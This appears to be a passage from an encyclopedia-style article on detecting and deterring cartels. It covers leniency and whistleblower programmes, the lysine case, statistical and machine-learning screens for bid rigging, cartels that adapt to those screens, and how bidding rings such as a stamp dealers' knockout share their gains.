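In Joseph Harrington's (2008) model, the authority should usually give full immunity to the first firm to confess, but no leniency if the authority is likely to win a conviction without the firm's help. He and Myong-Hun Chang later accounted for prosecutors' limited time. If handling confessions takes up that time, prosecutors may investigate fewer of the cartels that nobody reports, and the total number of cartels can rise.

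Leniency poses a further risk with one-off deals such as bribes. Paolo Buccirossi and Spagnolo (2006) showed that a modest leniency policy can let one party credibly threaten to report the other for breaking its promise, and so enforce a deal that no court would uphold.

### Evidence from indictments and experiments

Nathan Miller (2009) reasoned that an effective leniency programme should first increase cartel discoveries, as members of existing cartels confess, and then reduce them below their original level, as fewer new cartels form. He tested this on all the cartel cases that the US government brought in the 20 years from 1985. Discoveries rose after the 1993 leniency reform and later fell below their pre-reform level. Using his model, he estimated that the reform cut the rate at which cartels formed by 59% and raised the rate at which prosecutors detected them by 62%.

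Miller could not observe undiscovered cartels, so these estimates depend on his model of how cartels form and end. Prosecutors also began to concentrate on large international cases in the 1990s. These cases take longer, which could partly explain a fall in the number of cases.

Studies of other countries are less conclusive about deterrence. Steffen Brenner (2009) found that Europe's 1996 leniency notice shortened investigations by about a year and a half, but found no clear sign that it made cartels less stable. That notice was weaker than later versions. Ailin Dong, Massimo Massa and Alminas Žaldokas (2019) studied 63 countries and found that profit margins fell after leniency laws were adopted. Firms also made more acquisitions, much as British companies had merged after losing their price agreements.

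In laboratory experiments, researchers can see every cartel, including those that go unreported. Maria Bigoni, Sven-Olof Fridolfsson, Chloé Le Coq and Spagnolo (2012) had pairs of subjects set prices repeatedly and choose whether to discuss them, at the risk of a fine. Fines without leniency reduced the number of cartels but raised prices in those that formed, because subjects punished partners who broke the agreement by reporting the cartel, even when they were fined too. Leniency deterred more cartels, but those that still formed were more stable. Subjects reported cartels systematically, and prices fell, only when informers received a reward.

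In a 2015 experiment, a high fine combined with immunity for informers deterred collusion even when the authority had no chance of detecting it, because the subjects feared that they would report each other. The effect is probably weaker in long-standing cartels, since a manager who has worked with a competitor for years may trust him more than a student trusts a stranger in a laboratory.

### Why firms apply less often

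OECD figures show that leniency applications fell by more than half worldwide in the years after 2015. Leniency may have deterred cartels, leaving fewer to report. Alternatively, firms may have confessed the old cartels in the first decade, while new ones became better at hiding. Either could have happened without any weakening of the incentive to confess, and the two explanations cannot be distinguished by counting applications.

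Lawyers who advise companies often blame private damages. In the two-firm example, suppose that each firm would owe its customers damages D once anyone proved the cartel. A cheat who stays silent risks the fine and the damages with a probability of 15%. One who reports escapes the fine but is certain to face the customers. Reporting is cheaper only if

D < 0.15(F + D), or D < 0.18F.

With a fine of 100, a cartel member does better to stay silent if damages exceed about 18. If investigators have already arrived and the chance of conviction has risen to 80%, reporting is the better choice as long as damages are below 400. Damages are therefore likely to discourage the confessions authorities need most, which come from members of cartels that nobody suspects.

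Lawmakers have tried to protect leniency applicants in damages suits. Since 2004, firms granted leniency in the United States have owed only actual damages on their own sales, rather than triple damages on the whole cartel's sales, if they help their victims' lawyers. Under a 2014 EU directive, a firm with immunity normally has to compensate only its own direct and indirect buyers, and courts cannot order it to hand over its leniency statement. The threat of damages may explain part of the decline in leniency applications in Europe, but the decline began before most countries had applied the directive, so it cannot explain all of it unless firms anticipated the change.

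A member of an international cartel also has to consider every country where it sold the product. It may be the first to confess in Brussels but the second in Seoul, and a confession to one authority can alert the rest. Applying for leniency therefore becomes costlier as more countries offer it. Authorities may also have reduced the pressure to confess by waiting for applicants and opening fewer investigations on their own. More inspections or statistical screening would address this problem, but not the cost of the damages a confessing firm may have to pay.

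### The lysine case

An individual can expose a cartel that no company is ready to report. Mark Whitacre ran the division that made lysine, an animal feed additive, at the American agricultural company Archer Daniels Midland. In 1992 he told his superiors that a Japanese competitor had sabotaged the plant, and the company called in the FBI. Whitacre's wife knew that he was fixing prices and threatened to tell the agents if he did not, so he confessed to them that November.

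For more than two years he secretly recorded his colleagues and competitors. The FBI collected hundreds of hours of tape from meetings in cities including Tokyo, Paris, Mexico City and Hong Kong, where the companies discussed prices and divided up sales. Besides ADM, the cartel included two Japanese and two Korean producers. It had raised the price by 70% in its first nine months, though the starting price was low because ADM's entry into the market had set off a price war.

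Agents raided ADM in June 1995. The Asian companies pleaded guilty the following year and agreed to help prosecute ADM, which then pleaded guilty too. ADM was fined $70 million of the $105 million that the lysine producers paid, plus $30 million for a citric acid cartel. Lysine buyers recovered between $80 million and $100 million. In 1998 a jury convicted three ADM executives, who eventually received prison terms totalling 99 months.

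Whitacre was one of the three. He had stolen $9 million from ADM while working for the FBI, so he lost his immunity and received an additional nine-year sentence for fraud. His dishonesty would have ruined a case that depended on his word, but jurors could hear the other participants on tape.

The lysine investigation began with an unpaid insider and his wife rather than the leniency policy, which the department redesigned while the secret recordings were still being made. The investigation probably helped the policy afterwards. Prosecutors went on to uncover cartels in vitamins and graphite electrodes, and executives who had seen an ADM vice-chairman go to prison had more reason to confess first.

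### Bounties for individuals

Reward programmes differ mainly in whether the payment grows with the offence.

| Programme | Payment | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| US False Claims Act | 15–30% of the recovery | Fraud against the federal government |
| US securities and commodities regulators | 10–30% of the money collected | Penalties above $1 million |
| US antitrust programme | 15–30% of the criminal fine | Fine of at least $1 million and a link to the postal service |
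| South Korea's competition authority | Up to 3 billion won (about $2 million) | Evidence that proves the cartel |
| UK competition authority | Up to £250,000 | At the authority's discretion |

American financial regulators have paid informers since a 2010 reform. The commodities regulator, the CFTC, paid one person nearly $200 million in 2021, reportedly for information about traders at different banks colluding to rig benchmark interest rates. In September 2026, it made 15 awards worth over $158 million (Fuson 2026, *CFTC Grants 15 Whistleblower Awards Totaling Over $158 Million*). The securities regulator, the SEC, issued 14 award orders in the last nine days of that month (Smoak 2026, *SEC Continues Flood of Whistleblower Awards*).

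Large payments show that officials found the information useful, but not how much of it they would have received without paying. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales (2010) offer a better test in a study of 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. In health care, where informers can often sue under the False Claims Act, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. This large gap may partly reflect other differences between health care and those industries.

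South Korea has paid for information about cartels since the 2000s. In 2021 it gave about 1.75 billion won to the person who exposed steelmakers colluding over the price of scrap. Britain reintroduced rewards in 2008 with a limit of £100,000, which it raised to £250,000 in 2023. Even the higher amount may be too little for a manager who expects never to work in the industry again.

The US antitrust reward programme opened in July 2025. The Justice Department's antitrust lawyers have no power to pay informers, so they use a law that lets the Postal Service pay them. The offence must therefore affect the Postal Service, though the harm can be slight. Foley & Lardner's *Department Of Justice Launches Program To Reward Antitrust Whistleblowers* (2025) estimates that a conspiracy affecting $20 million of sales would bring a fine of $4 million to $8 million and earn the informer $600,000 to $2.4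 million.

The first award, of $1 million, came in January 2026 in a case against EBLOCK, which runs online auctions of used cars. Employees at a platform it had bought were sharing confidential bids with another company, agreeing on the most that either would pay, and placing fake bids to push up the price when they resold the cars. EBLOCK did not stop them promptly and agreed to a $3.28 million fine. According to the Justice Department's *Antitrust Division and U.S. Postal Service Make First-Ever Whistleblower Payment*, the conspirators sent documents by post, which was enough of a link to the Postal Service. An official later spoke of a "frenzy" of new reports, according to Morgan Lewis' *DOJ Pays First Whistleblower Award Under Antitrust Whistleblower Rewards Program* (2026), but by the autumn of 2026 the department had given no numbers and no second award had become public.

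King & Spalding's *The Antitrust Division's New Whistleblower Rewards Program* (2026) explains that employees and their companies now both have a reason to report a cartel quickly. An employee can report it while the company's lawyers are still investigating, and if he obtains leniency for himself, his company cannot get it. But once the company has a marker, its employees probably lose the chance of a reward, because they would have to cooperate anyway. An employee who complains internally first keeps his place for 120 days. He can also earn a reward after an investigation has begun by explaining coded messages or identifying more participants, unless he has already received a subpoena.

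Bounties could make a cartel considerably more likely to be detected if many people know about it. If ten employees each have a 2% chance of reporting in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 18%, more than the 15% in the example. Cécile Aubert, Patrick Rey and William Kovacic (2006) argue that companies would have to pay potential informers to stay quiet, so rewards make collusion more expensive even when nobody reports. They also point out that rewards can harm honest businesses, because companies may distrust new staff or keep underperforming employees who know too much.

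The effect of a reward programme depends partly on whether participants in the crime can collect. A separate programme for fraud in health care and public benefits, which the Justice Department (2026) announced in October, pays informers as soon as prosecutors bring charges. A&O Shearman's *DOJ Launches Fraud Whistleblower Incentive Program Offering Up-Front Rewards At Charging Stage* (2026) puts the rewards at $10,000 to $30,000 and notes that the programme excludes nearly everyone who took a meaningful part in the crime. This rule keeps the government from paying criminals, but applied to cartels it would exclude most of the people who attended the meetings. In Bigoni's experiment, denying leniency to ringleaders did not change how many cartels formed, but it raised their prices.

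### False reports and retaliation

Someone who expects a share of a fine may exaggerate or invent a cartel. Most programmes pay only after the authority has collected money, so a false report earns nothing unless a court or a frightened company accepts it. *CFTC Grants $11M To 14 Whistleblowers In Fraud Case* (Jarvis, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the commodities regulator paid 14 people and rejected six other claims in the same case, partly because some of the six had supplied nothing significant. But an innocent company may still have to pay lawyers to answer an inquiry. Mondaq's *DOJ's New Whistleblower Rewards Program Raises Stakes For Antitrust Compliance* notes that the Justice Department has not explained how far it will filter out baseless complaints before opening an inquiry.

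Buccirossi, Immordino and Spagnolo (2021) concluded from a model that higher rewards for informers need to come with tougher penalties for lying and reasonably accurate courts. They advise against large bounties in countries where courts often make mistakes. A reward set as a percentage of the fine can also tempt an informer to wait, since the fine grows with the cartel's sales. The risk that a colleague will report first limits this temptation, but only if several people know about the cartel.

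Retaliation probably deters more informers than any leniency or reward programme attracts. In 82% of cases where Dyck and his co-authors could identify the employee who had exposed a fraud, the employee reported losing their job, resigning under pressure or being given a much reduced role.

In 1973 Stanley Adams gave the European Commission documents about the anticompetitive practices of his employer, the Swiss drug company Hoffmann-La Roche. Commission officials passed copies to the company, and these helped it identify him. Swiss police arrested him when he visited the country at the end of 1974, and his wife killed herself while he was in custody. A Swiss court convicted him of economic espionage. In 1985 the Court of Justice held the Commission liable for half of his losses.

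Informers can now send the Commission anonymous messages through an encrypted channel. A 2019 EU directive requires member states to provide safe ways of reporting and to forbid retaliation. An employer that dismisses someone after a report has to prove that it had another reason. A 2020 US law entitles employees who report cartels to reinstatement, back pay and compensation, but it does not protect those who planned and initiated the offence. These remedies are more useful to someone who wants the old job back than to a manager whom every other company in the industry now refuses to hire.

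## Detection: inspections, statistical screens and audits

Firms have more reason to confess when they think the authorities may find the cartel anyway. Authorities therefore follow up complaints, study whole industries and search bidding data for suspicious patterns. Once they have grounds for suspicion, they can inspect companies without warning.

### Complaints, market studies and surprise inspections

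The people who handle bids are often the first to notice collusion. They may see the same spelling mistake in two bids, or learn that the winner has hired a losing bidder as a subcontractor. The investigation behind Britain's 2009 fines on construction firms began in 2004 with a complaint about tenders at a Nottingham hospital. Officials later found signs of collusion in more than 4,000 tenders involving over 1,000 companies.

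A buyer who has always paid the cartel's price has nothing to compare it with and may never complain. In a market study, the authority demands data and documents from a whole industry without accusing any company of an offence. The European Commission's inquiry into medicines, opened in 2008, led to cases against manufacturers that had paid rivals to delay cheaper generic versions. Such a study can take more than a year, which gives firms time to destroy evidence, so the Commission began this one with surprise inspections.

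In an inspection, often called a dawn raid, officials arrive at several companies at the same time so that none can warn the others. The Commission's inspectors may enter offices, copy files, seal rooms overnight and ask staff to explain documents. They can also search managers' homes with a judge's approval. A company that obstructs them risks a fine of up to 1% of its turnover. The Commission fined the German energy company E.ON €38 million after inspectors found a broken seal on a room where they had stored documents overnight. In 2024 it fined IFF, one of the fragrance makers in the Unilever case, €15.9 million because a senior employee had deleted WhatsApp messages exchanged with a competitor.

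Officials need grounds for suspicion before they may search a company. In January 2024 the European Commission inspected several tyre makers that it suspected of signalling prices to one another in public statements. Michelin challenged the inspection order, and in July 2025 the EU's General Court annulled it for part of the period under investigation because the Commission had too little evidence for those years. An authority without an informer therefore needs another basis for suspicion, and bidding records are an inexpensive source.

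### The variance screen

A screen is a statistical test that flags prices or bids that look coordinated. The variance screen measures how widely the bids in a tender are spread:

CV = s/b̄,

where b̄ is the mean of the bids and s is their standard deviation. Dividing by the mean makes large and small contracts comparable.

Suppose five builders bid 95, 100, 106, 112 and 120 for a job. The mean is 106.6 and the standard deviation is 9.8, so the coefficient of variation (CV) is about 0.092. In a second tender, the bids are 118, 120, 121, 121.5 and 122, which gives a mean of 120.5, a standard deviation of 1.6 and a CV of about 0.013.

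The second set looks more like a bidding ring. Firms that have agreed to lose still have to submit bids that look serious, known as cover bids. They don't need to work out what the job would cost them, so they can take the chosen winner's price and add a few per cent. The winner's price is often close to the most the buyer will pay, which leaves little room for cover bids above it.

*On suspicious tracks* (2023), a study of Swiss railway procurement, uses several such measures. One common screen divides the gap between the two lowest bids by the standard deviation of the losing bids. The result is 0.6 in the first example and 2.3 in the second, where the losing bids are close together and well above the winning bid.

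Honest bids can cluster too. Fuel suppliers that buy from the same refinery have almost the same costs, and road builders may price a routine job from the same published list. Strong competition also pushes bids towards cost. A low coefficient of variation (CV) is therefore stronger evidence of collusion when bids in similar tenders, or in the same market at another time, have a much higher one.

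In 2006, Rosa Abrantes-Metz and her co-authors compared the prices the US military paid for seafood before and after a bidding ring collapsed. The average price fell by 16%, and the standard deviation of prices more than tripled. They then searched for areas of unusually steady petrol prices around Louisville, Kentucky, and found none.

Switzerland's competition commission used the variance screen to help open a case. Its economists obtained several years of road-building bids from the canton of St Gallen and noticed a group of local firms whose bids were close together whenever they competed for the same contract. They also checked whether the firms took turns winning. The results helped to justify inspections in 2013, and the commission fined eight companies in 2016.

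### Bids that do not follow costs

Robert Porter and Douglas Zona (1993) studied highway contracts on Long Island, New York, where they had good reason to suspect five firms of running a ring. They modelled how a firm's bids depended on cost factors such as its capacity and the amount of work it already had. Among the other firms, these factors predicted both who bid lowest and how the losing bids ranked. Within the suspected ring, they helped to predict the lowest bid but not the order of the rest, as one would expect if the losers had not worked out their costs.

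In a 1999 study of Ohio dairies that supplied milk to schools, Porter and Zona looked for collusion by comparing the dairies' bids with their distance from the schools. Delivery costs rise with distance, and so did most dairies' bids. But the suspected dairies around Cincinnati bid higher close to home than in districts farther away, as if they were protecting their own territories and competing elsewhere. Porter and Zona estimated that collusion had raised prices by about 6.5% on average.

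Both studies compare a likely ring with other firms, so they rely on knowing whom to suspect. Patrick Bajari and Lixin Ye (2003) wanted tests that could identify the ring. They examined the part of each firm's bid that its distance, workload and other visible characteristics did not explain. If firms bid independently, the unexplained part of one firm's bid should not predict that of another's. Firms should also react to a rival's characteristics in the same way, whichever rival it is. When they applied these tests to road-sealing contracts in the American Midwest, a few pairs of firms looked suspicious, but a further comparison of models favoured competition.

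*Screening Adaptive Cartels* (Ortner, Chassang and colleagues, 2022) explains that the tests assume costs are independent once the observed characteristics are taken into account. If two honest builders visit a site and both find hard rock under the road, both will raise their bids, and a researcher who doesn't know about the rock could mistake this for collusion.

### Second rounds and near-ties in Japan

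The Japanese government used to keep secret the highest price it would accept for a construction project. If every bid was above it, officials asked the same firms to bid again. *Detecting Large-Scale Collusion in Procurement Auctions* (Kawai and Nakabayashi, 2022) used these second rounds to search for collusion in about 42,000 auctions worth some $40 billion.

Two firms whose first bids were almost equal probably had similar costs, so either should have had a fair chance of bidding lowest in the second round. Yet the firm that came first by a tiny margin nearly always came first again, while firms in second and third place often changed places. A ring would produce both patterns if it protected its chosen winner in every round and did not care about the order of the losers.

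Kawai and Nakabayashi identified more than 1,000 firms whose conduct was inconsistent with competition. These firms had won about 15,000 projects, or 37% of the total, though they may not have rigged all of them. A 2014 draft of the paper attributed about 7,600 projects to such firms, close to a fifth of its sample. The pattern is therefore more certain than the amount of collusion behind it.

Bidding rings often take turns winning, but honest firms may appear to do so as well, because a builder that has just won a contract is busy and bids higher for the next one. A firm that wins the same contract every year may simply be the cheapest. Kawai, Nakabayashi and colleagues (2022), in *Using Bid Rotation and Incumbency to Detect Collusion*, therefore compare winners and losers whose bids were almost the same. Under competition, such firms should on average be equally busy and equally likely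 to have held the contract before. If the narrow winners are regularly less busy, cost differences are a poor explanation. They tried the method on the Ohio milk auctions and on Japanese municipal contracts.

### Tests that competitive firms pass

A safe test is one that competitive firms pass with a probability approaching one as the data accumulate, whatever their costs and market. Chassang, Kawai and colleagues (2022) built such a test in *Robust Screens for Noncompetitive Bidding in Procurement Auctions* after noticing that winning bids in Japan tended to have hardly any losing bids just above them.

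Suppose a firm bids 100 in each of 100 auctions and wins 20, and no rival bids below 101 in those 20. If the firm had bid just under 101, it would have won the same contracts and been paid almost 1% more, with the same costs, whatever those were. A firm trying to earn as much as possible from each auction would not keep bidding 100.

More generally, let D(ρ) be the share of auctions that a firm would have won if it had raised all its bids by a fraction ρ. Its revenue would have been proportional to (1 + ρ)D(ρ). If revenue rises with ρ, profit must rise too, because higher bids win no additional contracts and so add no costs. The firm then fails the test. Suppose instead that three rivals in the example had bid between 100 and 101. A 1% increase would have reduced revenue from 2,000 to 17 × 101 = 1,717. Whether it would have raised profit depends on the cost of carrying out the three lost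 contracts, which an outsider does not know, so the firm passes.

The missing bids were more common in auctions with high winning prices, and in industries that were investigated, they were more common before the investigation than after it. The ring may leave this gap so that its chosen winner does not lose by accident. In *The Value of Privacy in Cartels* (Kawai, Nakabayashi and Ortner, 2021), the chosen winner keeps its exact bid secret even from the other members and varies it unpredictably.

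A test is "safe" only under a particular definition of competition. Chassang and Ortner point out that a firm may bid below cost to gain experience that will make its later work cheaper. It would then fail a test based on current profit without colluding. A firm that misjudges its rivals could also fail. They consider it an open question how to define competition in industries where one contract changes the cost of later work. Even so, a judge would probably find a failed safe test harder to dismiss than a low CV.

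### Machine learning

Several screens together may be more informative than any one alone. Researchers train an algorithm on the results of many screens for past tenders, each labelled as rigged or not, and it learns which combinations of results separate the two groups. Manuel García Rodríguez and his co-authors (2022) tested eleven algorithms on cartel cases from Brazil, Italy, Japan, Switzerland and the United States. The algorithms detected collusion reasonably well even with little information about each tender, but they needed data from many past auctions.

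A country that has never prosecuted a bidding ring lacks such records, so Martin Huber, David Imhof and Rieko Ishii (2022) tested whether it could use a model trained on another country's data. Models trained and tested on Japanese data from Okinawa classified between 88% and 97% of tenders correctly. Accuracy fell when they trained a model on Swiss data and tested it on Japanese data, or the reverse, because honest Japanese bids were in some respects similar to rigged Swiss ones. They concluded that it is better to train a separate model for each country, although Idowu and colleagues cite the study as evidence that such models transfer effectively. In *Deep learning for detecting bid rigging* (2021), Huber and Imhof turned pairs of firms' bids into pictures for an image-recognition program and also found lower accuracy across borders, although it often remained fairly high.

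Cartels that include only some of the bidders are harder to detect because the honest bids hide the cluster of rigged ones. To address this, Wallimann, Imhof and Huber (2020), in *A Machine Learning Approach for Flagging Incomplete Bid-rigging Cartels*, calculated each screen for every group of three or four bids in a tender. Suppose three ring members bid 118, 120 and 121, and two outsiders bid 127 and 136. The CV of all five bids is 0.059, which might not attract attention. But of the ten possible groups of three, the one made up of ring members has a CV of only 0.013. In the honest tender from the earlier example, the lowest CV for any group of three is 0.055.

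With ten bidders there are 120 groups of three, and a few of these groups will have bids that are close together by chance. Wallimann and his co-authors therefore used the average and median across the groups as well as the minimum. Their method outperformed earlier ones on incomplete Swiss cartels. *Detecting bid-rigging coalitions in different countries and auction formats* (Imhof and Wallimann, 2021) classified groups of firms directly and got 90% right in Swiss, Japanese and Italian data. *Machine Learning for Detecting Collusion and Capacity Withholding in Wholesale Electricity Markets* (Proz and Huber, 2025) applied subgroup screens to power companies' offers. Most of the screens differed clearly between collusive and competitive periods.

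Screens can also use words as data. Tomaso Duso, Joseph Harrington and two co-authors (2025) searched more than 300,000 transcripts of earnings calls, in which managers discuss results with investors, for expressions that might invite competitors to restrain output or raise prices. Their method informed the Commission's tyre inspections in 2024. A manager may have good reason to tell shareholders that the industry has too much capacity, so investigators can use a suspicious phrase only to decide where to look. Inspectors need more than that, as the General Court's ruling in the Michelin case shows.

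All models trained on past cases share a weakness because their labels come from cartels that somebody discovered. Tenders labelled as honest may include undetected collusion, and a model will be best at finding rings that behave like those already caught and may do worse with better-run ones. Some collusion may not show up in price levels at all. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (2026) argues that audits of price levels cannot detect firms that coordinate while each firm's own prices look competitive.

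### How often a flagged tender is rigged

Suppose an authority screens 1,000 tenders, of which 5%, or 50, are rigged. The screen flags 80% of the rigged tenders, or 40, and wrongly flags 10% of the 950 honest ones, or 95. Only 40 of the 135 flagged tenders, or about 30%, are rigged.

A model that classifies 90% of both kinds of tender correctly is hardly better. It flags 45 rigged tenders and 95 honest ones, so only 32% of its flags are correct. Reducing false alarms has a much larger effect. If the first screen wrongly flagged only 1% of honest tenders, 81% of its flags would be correct. The accuracy rates in machine-learning studies come from samples with many known cartels, so an authority cannot use them to judge how often a flag would be correct in ordinary tenders.

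Before sending inspectors, authorities can also check the flagged tenders another way, such as by auditing the bid documents for copied calculations or looking for payments between the bidders. If this check has the same error rates as the screen, and its mistakes are unrelated to the screen's, 32 rigged tenders and 9 or 10 honest ones remain flagged. A second price screen would help less, because whatever made honest bids look suspicious the first time would probably do so again.

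In *A Field Experiment on Antitrust Compliance*, Kawai and Nakabayashi (2023) screened construction companies for collusion with two tests, each set so that 5% of competitive firms would fail by chance. On one test, about 15% of firms failed, so as many as a third of those could have been false alarms. The researchers then examined plots of each firm's bids and kept only the 240 clearest cases. They estimate that if they had instead chosen the 240 firms with the strongest test statistics, about 2% would have been false alarms.

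### Screening by authorities

South Korea's competition authority has collected public tender data automatically since 2006. Its system scores each tender on signs of collusion, such as few bidders and a winning price close to the buyer's estimate. By 2022, Brazil, Switzerland and the United Kingdom also had screening programmes, according to Ortner and colleagues. Spain's authority has since built a machine-learning tool called BRAVA to classify bids. The United Kingdom's authority said in early 2025 it was testing an AI tool on government tenders. Authorities rarely publish how many flagged tenders turn out to be rigged, which makes their tools hard to compare.

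Outsiders can also run screens if the bids are public. *Recurrent losers* (2026) searches for networks of firms that submit cover bids, using records that the Philippine public works department publishes online. Buyers have an advantage over researchers and authorities because they can respond to a suspicious result by inviting new bidders, without having to prove collusion.

### Cartels that adapt to screens

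A ring that knows about the variance screen can spread out its losing bids. Ortner and his co-authors think this may have happened in the Japanese city of Tsuchiura, where earlier research had found evidence of collusion. In about 400 auctions between 2007 and 2009, few losing bids came close to the winning bid, and few winning bids came close to the highest price the city would accept. The evidence is suggestive, since secrecy within the ring could also explain the missing bids. But if the firms were avoiding a screen for close bids, they created the gap that the safe test for missing bids detects.

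Kawai and Nakabayashi tested adaptation directly with their 240 firms, all of which bid for government contracts awarded to the bid with the highest ratio of quality to price. When firms compete, winners and losers with nearly the same ratio should on average have bid nearly the same price. Rings often broke this pattern because, when they chose a winner with low quality scores, its higher-quality rivals had to bid much higher prices to be sure of losing. Before the Japanese authorities investigated the paving company Nippo in 2013, narrow losers in the auctions it entered bid about 3.7% more than the winner. Afterwards the difference was close to zero.

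In February 2019 the researchers sent letters to 106 of the firms, chosen at random in groups that often bid together. Each letter explained the test, showed the firm a chart of its own bids beside Nippo's and listed the auctions involved. Afterwards the test no longer found collusion among the firms that received letters, but it still did among the others.

But prices barely changed. More of the losing firms now bid above the maximum price, where they could neither win nor produce a suspicious near-tie. Narrow winners still tended to have less work in hand than narrow losers, which suggests the firms were taking turns. Kawai and Nakabayashi concluded that the firms had kept colluding and hidden the evidence. In their 2024 version, they describe the first result a little more cautiously, writing that the test became "less able" to reject competition.

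The letters came from academics, and nobody published the firms' names. Dealers on the Nasdaq stock exchange, by contrast, changed their quotes as soon as newspapers reported signs of collusion. An authority might still tell firms about a suspicious result to persuade one to apply for leniency, but the experiment suggests it should secure the evidence first.

Poorly chosen screens can even help a cartel. In the two-firm example, with a profit of 100 but a discount factor of only 0.4, staying in the cartel is worth 50/0.6, or 83, while cheating brings in 100, so the cartel cannot last. If the authority fines both firms 50 whenever prices suddenly jump or collapse, staying in is still worth 83, because the price stays high and steady while the firms collude and the screen never flags them. But cheating sets off a price war, which leads to the fine in the next period. Cheating is then worth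 only 100 − 0.4 × 50 = 80, and the cartel holds.

With a safe test, the cartel cannot use the authority against a cheat in this way, because a firm that leaves the cartel and bids competitively throughout the period under review will almost certainly pass, whatever its former partners do. Ortner and his co-authors prove that, with enough data, safe tests therefore create no new collusive equilibria (stable arrangements that firms could not have sustained without the screen). An authority can also use a riskier screen first, as long as it acts only against firms that also fail a safe test.

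Safe tests can also break up some cartels. Ortner and his co-authors construct one that flags firms that often lose by a very small margin. Suppose that preparing a bid costs at least 2% of the contract's maximum price. A competitive firm would bid only if it expected winning to earn it at least that much. If it lost by less than 0.1% in more than 5% of auctions, it could profit by cutting its bids by 0.1%. The extra contracts would be worth more than 5% of 2%, or 0.1%, per auction on average, while the lower price would cost it at most 0.1%.

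In their model, two identical firms would earn most if both always bid the maximum price, but the test detects that pattern. To pass, they have to accept lower prices while the authority is collecting data. They then have less to lose by cheating on each other just before data collection starts, so they cannot sustain such high prices then either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier period. A cartel whose members are barely patient enough to collude collapses. More patient firms can keep colluding by adapting their bids, and in the model they almost always pass, so an authority that rarely sees a firm fail a safe test cannot conclude that few firms are colluding.

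## Auction and market design against collusion

Screens are used to find collusion that has already happened, but a seller can use the rules of an auction to discourage it beforehand. The rules determine how much a member of a bidding ring gains by breaking the agreement and how quickly the others can respond.

Suppose three dealers want the same painting. It is worth 100 to the first, 90 to the second and 60 to the third. The first two form a ring and agree that the second will stay out. In an ascending auction, bidders openly raise the price until only one is left. Without the ring, bidding would stop at about 90, when the second dealer dropped out, but with the ring it stops at about 60. If the second dealer breaks his promise and bids, the first dealer hears the bid and outbids him, up to 100. The second dealer would have to pay at least 100 for a painting worth 90 to him, so he gains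 nothing by cheating.

In a sealed-bid auction, each dealer makes one secret offer and the highest bidder pays what he offered. To profit from the ring, the chosen winner has to bid just above 60, say 61. His partner can then bid 62, take the painting and gain 28. The ring discovers the betrayal only when the seller opens the envelopes, too late to win the painting. The chosen winner could protect himself by bidding 90, but then he would pay as much as he would without a ring.

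An ascending auction therefore lets a ring survive even if its members care nothing about the future, but members of a sealed-bid ring need another reason not to cheat. If the two dealers split their gain of 30 equally, the partner earns 15 by staying out and nearly 30 by cheating. If the same situation recurs at every sale and cheating ends the ring, the partner needs a discount factor of at least 0.5 to stay loyal. Paying him the full 30 would also keep him loyal, but the chosen winner would then do no better than in an honest auction.

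### How a ring picks its winner

The economist Marc Robinson formalised this comparison in 1985. He assumed that ring members honestly tell one another what the item is worth to them. Graham and Marshall (1987), in *Collusive Bidder Behavior*, considered this assumption a serious gap. A dealer may exaggerate his interest if he expects compensation for staying out, or play it down if he expects to pay for winning. Rings deal with this by holding a private auction among themselves, called a knockout.

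*Bidding Clubs in First-Price Auctions* describes how payments work in Graham and Marshall's version of a bidding ring. The ring's members announce their bids in advance, and only the highest bidder goes to the real auction. That bidder pays a "ring centre" whatever the collusion has saved them. The centre pays each member a fixed sum beforehand, set so that the centre breaks even on average.

In the example, the winner pays the seller 60 instead of 90, so he owes the centre 30. If 30 is also the average, each member receives 15. The winner ends up with 100 − 60 − 30 + 15 = 25, compared with 10 in an honest auction, and his partner gets 15 instead of nothing. Neither can gain by lying, because the winner's payment depends on his partner's bid rather than his own, and the fixed sum does not depend on anyone's bid.

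Preston McAfee and John McMillan (1992) studied sealed-bid auctions in which every bidder belongs to the same ring. If members can pay one another, they can in effect auction the item again among themselves and give the seller only the minimum price. If they cannot, their best strategy is for all interested members to submit the same bid and leave the choice of winner to chance. The item then often goes to a member who values it less than another does, so a ring that avoids payments for fear of leaving a trail earns less from colluding.

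Marshall and Marx (2006), in *Bidder collusion*, extended the theory to rings that face outside bidders, as rings usually do. They found that sealed bids offer little protection against a ring that controls its members' bids, for example by submitting all of them itself. But a ring that can only recommend bids has trouble preventing cheating. In the example, the chosen winner must bid about 90 to be safe from his partner. If he expects his partner not to bid, he will want to save money by bidding 61, but then his partner is tempted to outbid him. The higher bid makes sense only if the partner bids just below it.

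Marshall and Marx therefore suggest that bids close together may reveal such a ring. The Japanese rings that left a gap next to the winning bid may have done so because they met at so many tenders that they could discipline members in other ways. Even a ring that controls its members' bids may not control a shill, an outsider who secretly bids on a member's behalf. Marshall and Marx show that shills make collusion less profitable in sealed-bid auctions but make no difference in second-price auctions, where the winner pays the runner-up's bid, much as in an ascending auction.

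### The stamp dealers' ring

*A Study of the Internal Organization of a Bidding Cartel* (Asker, 2010) reconstructs a ring of 11 stamp dealers from records collected by the New York attorney general. The ring bought mostly at ascending auctions and lasted for 15 to 20 years, until a dealer outside it alerted the authorities in 1997. Before each public auction, the ring held a private one, called a knockout, in which members sent sealed bids for the lots they wanted to a New York taxi driver. He or another agent then bid at the public auction on behalf of each lot's highest knockout bidder, up to the amount of that member's knockout bid.

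At Sotheby's in June 1997, four members bid $9,000, $8,000, $7,500 and $5,100 in the knockout for one lot, which the ring then bought for $6,750. The $9,000 bidder took the stamps. He had to compensate the two members who had bid more than the final price, and the ring calculated what he owed in steps:

| Step | Size | Kept by the $9,000 bidder | To the $8,000 bidder | To the $7,500 bidder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
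| $6,750 to $7,500 | $750 | $375 | $187.50 | $187.50 |
| $7,500 to $8,000 | $500 | $250 | $250 | – |
| Total paid | | | $437.50 | $187.50 |

The $5,100 bidder received nothing, since he would have dropped out of an honest auction before the price reached $6,750.

Asker found no sign that members who lost a knockout went on to bid against the ring in the public auction. This absence of cheating is what one would expect in an ascending auction. But losing members received larger side payments the higher they had bid, so members bid more in the knockouts than the stamps were worth to them. Because the ring's agent treated the winning knockout bid as his limit, the ring sometimes pushed the public price above what it would have been without collusion.

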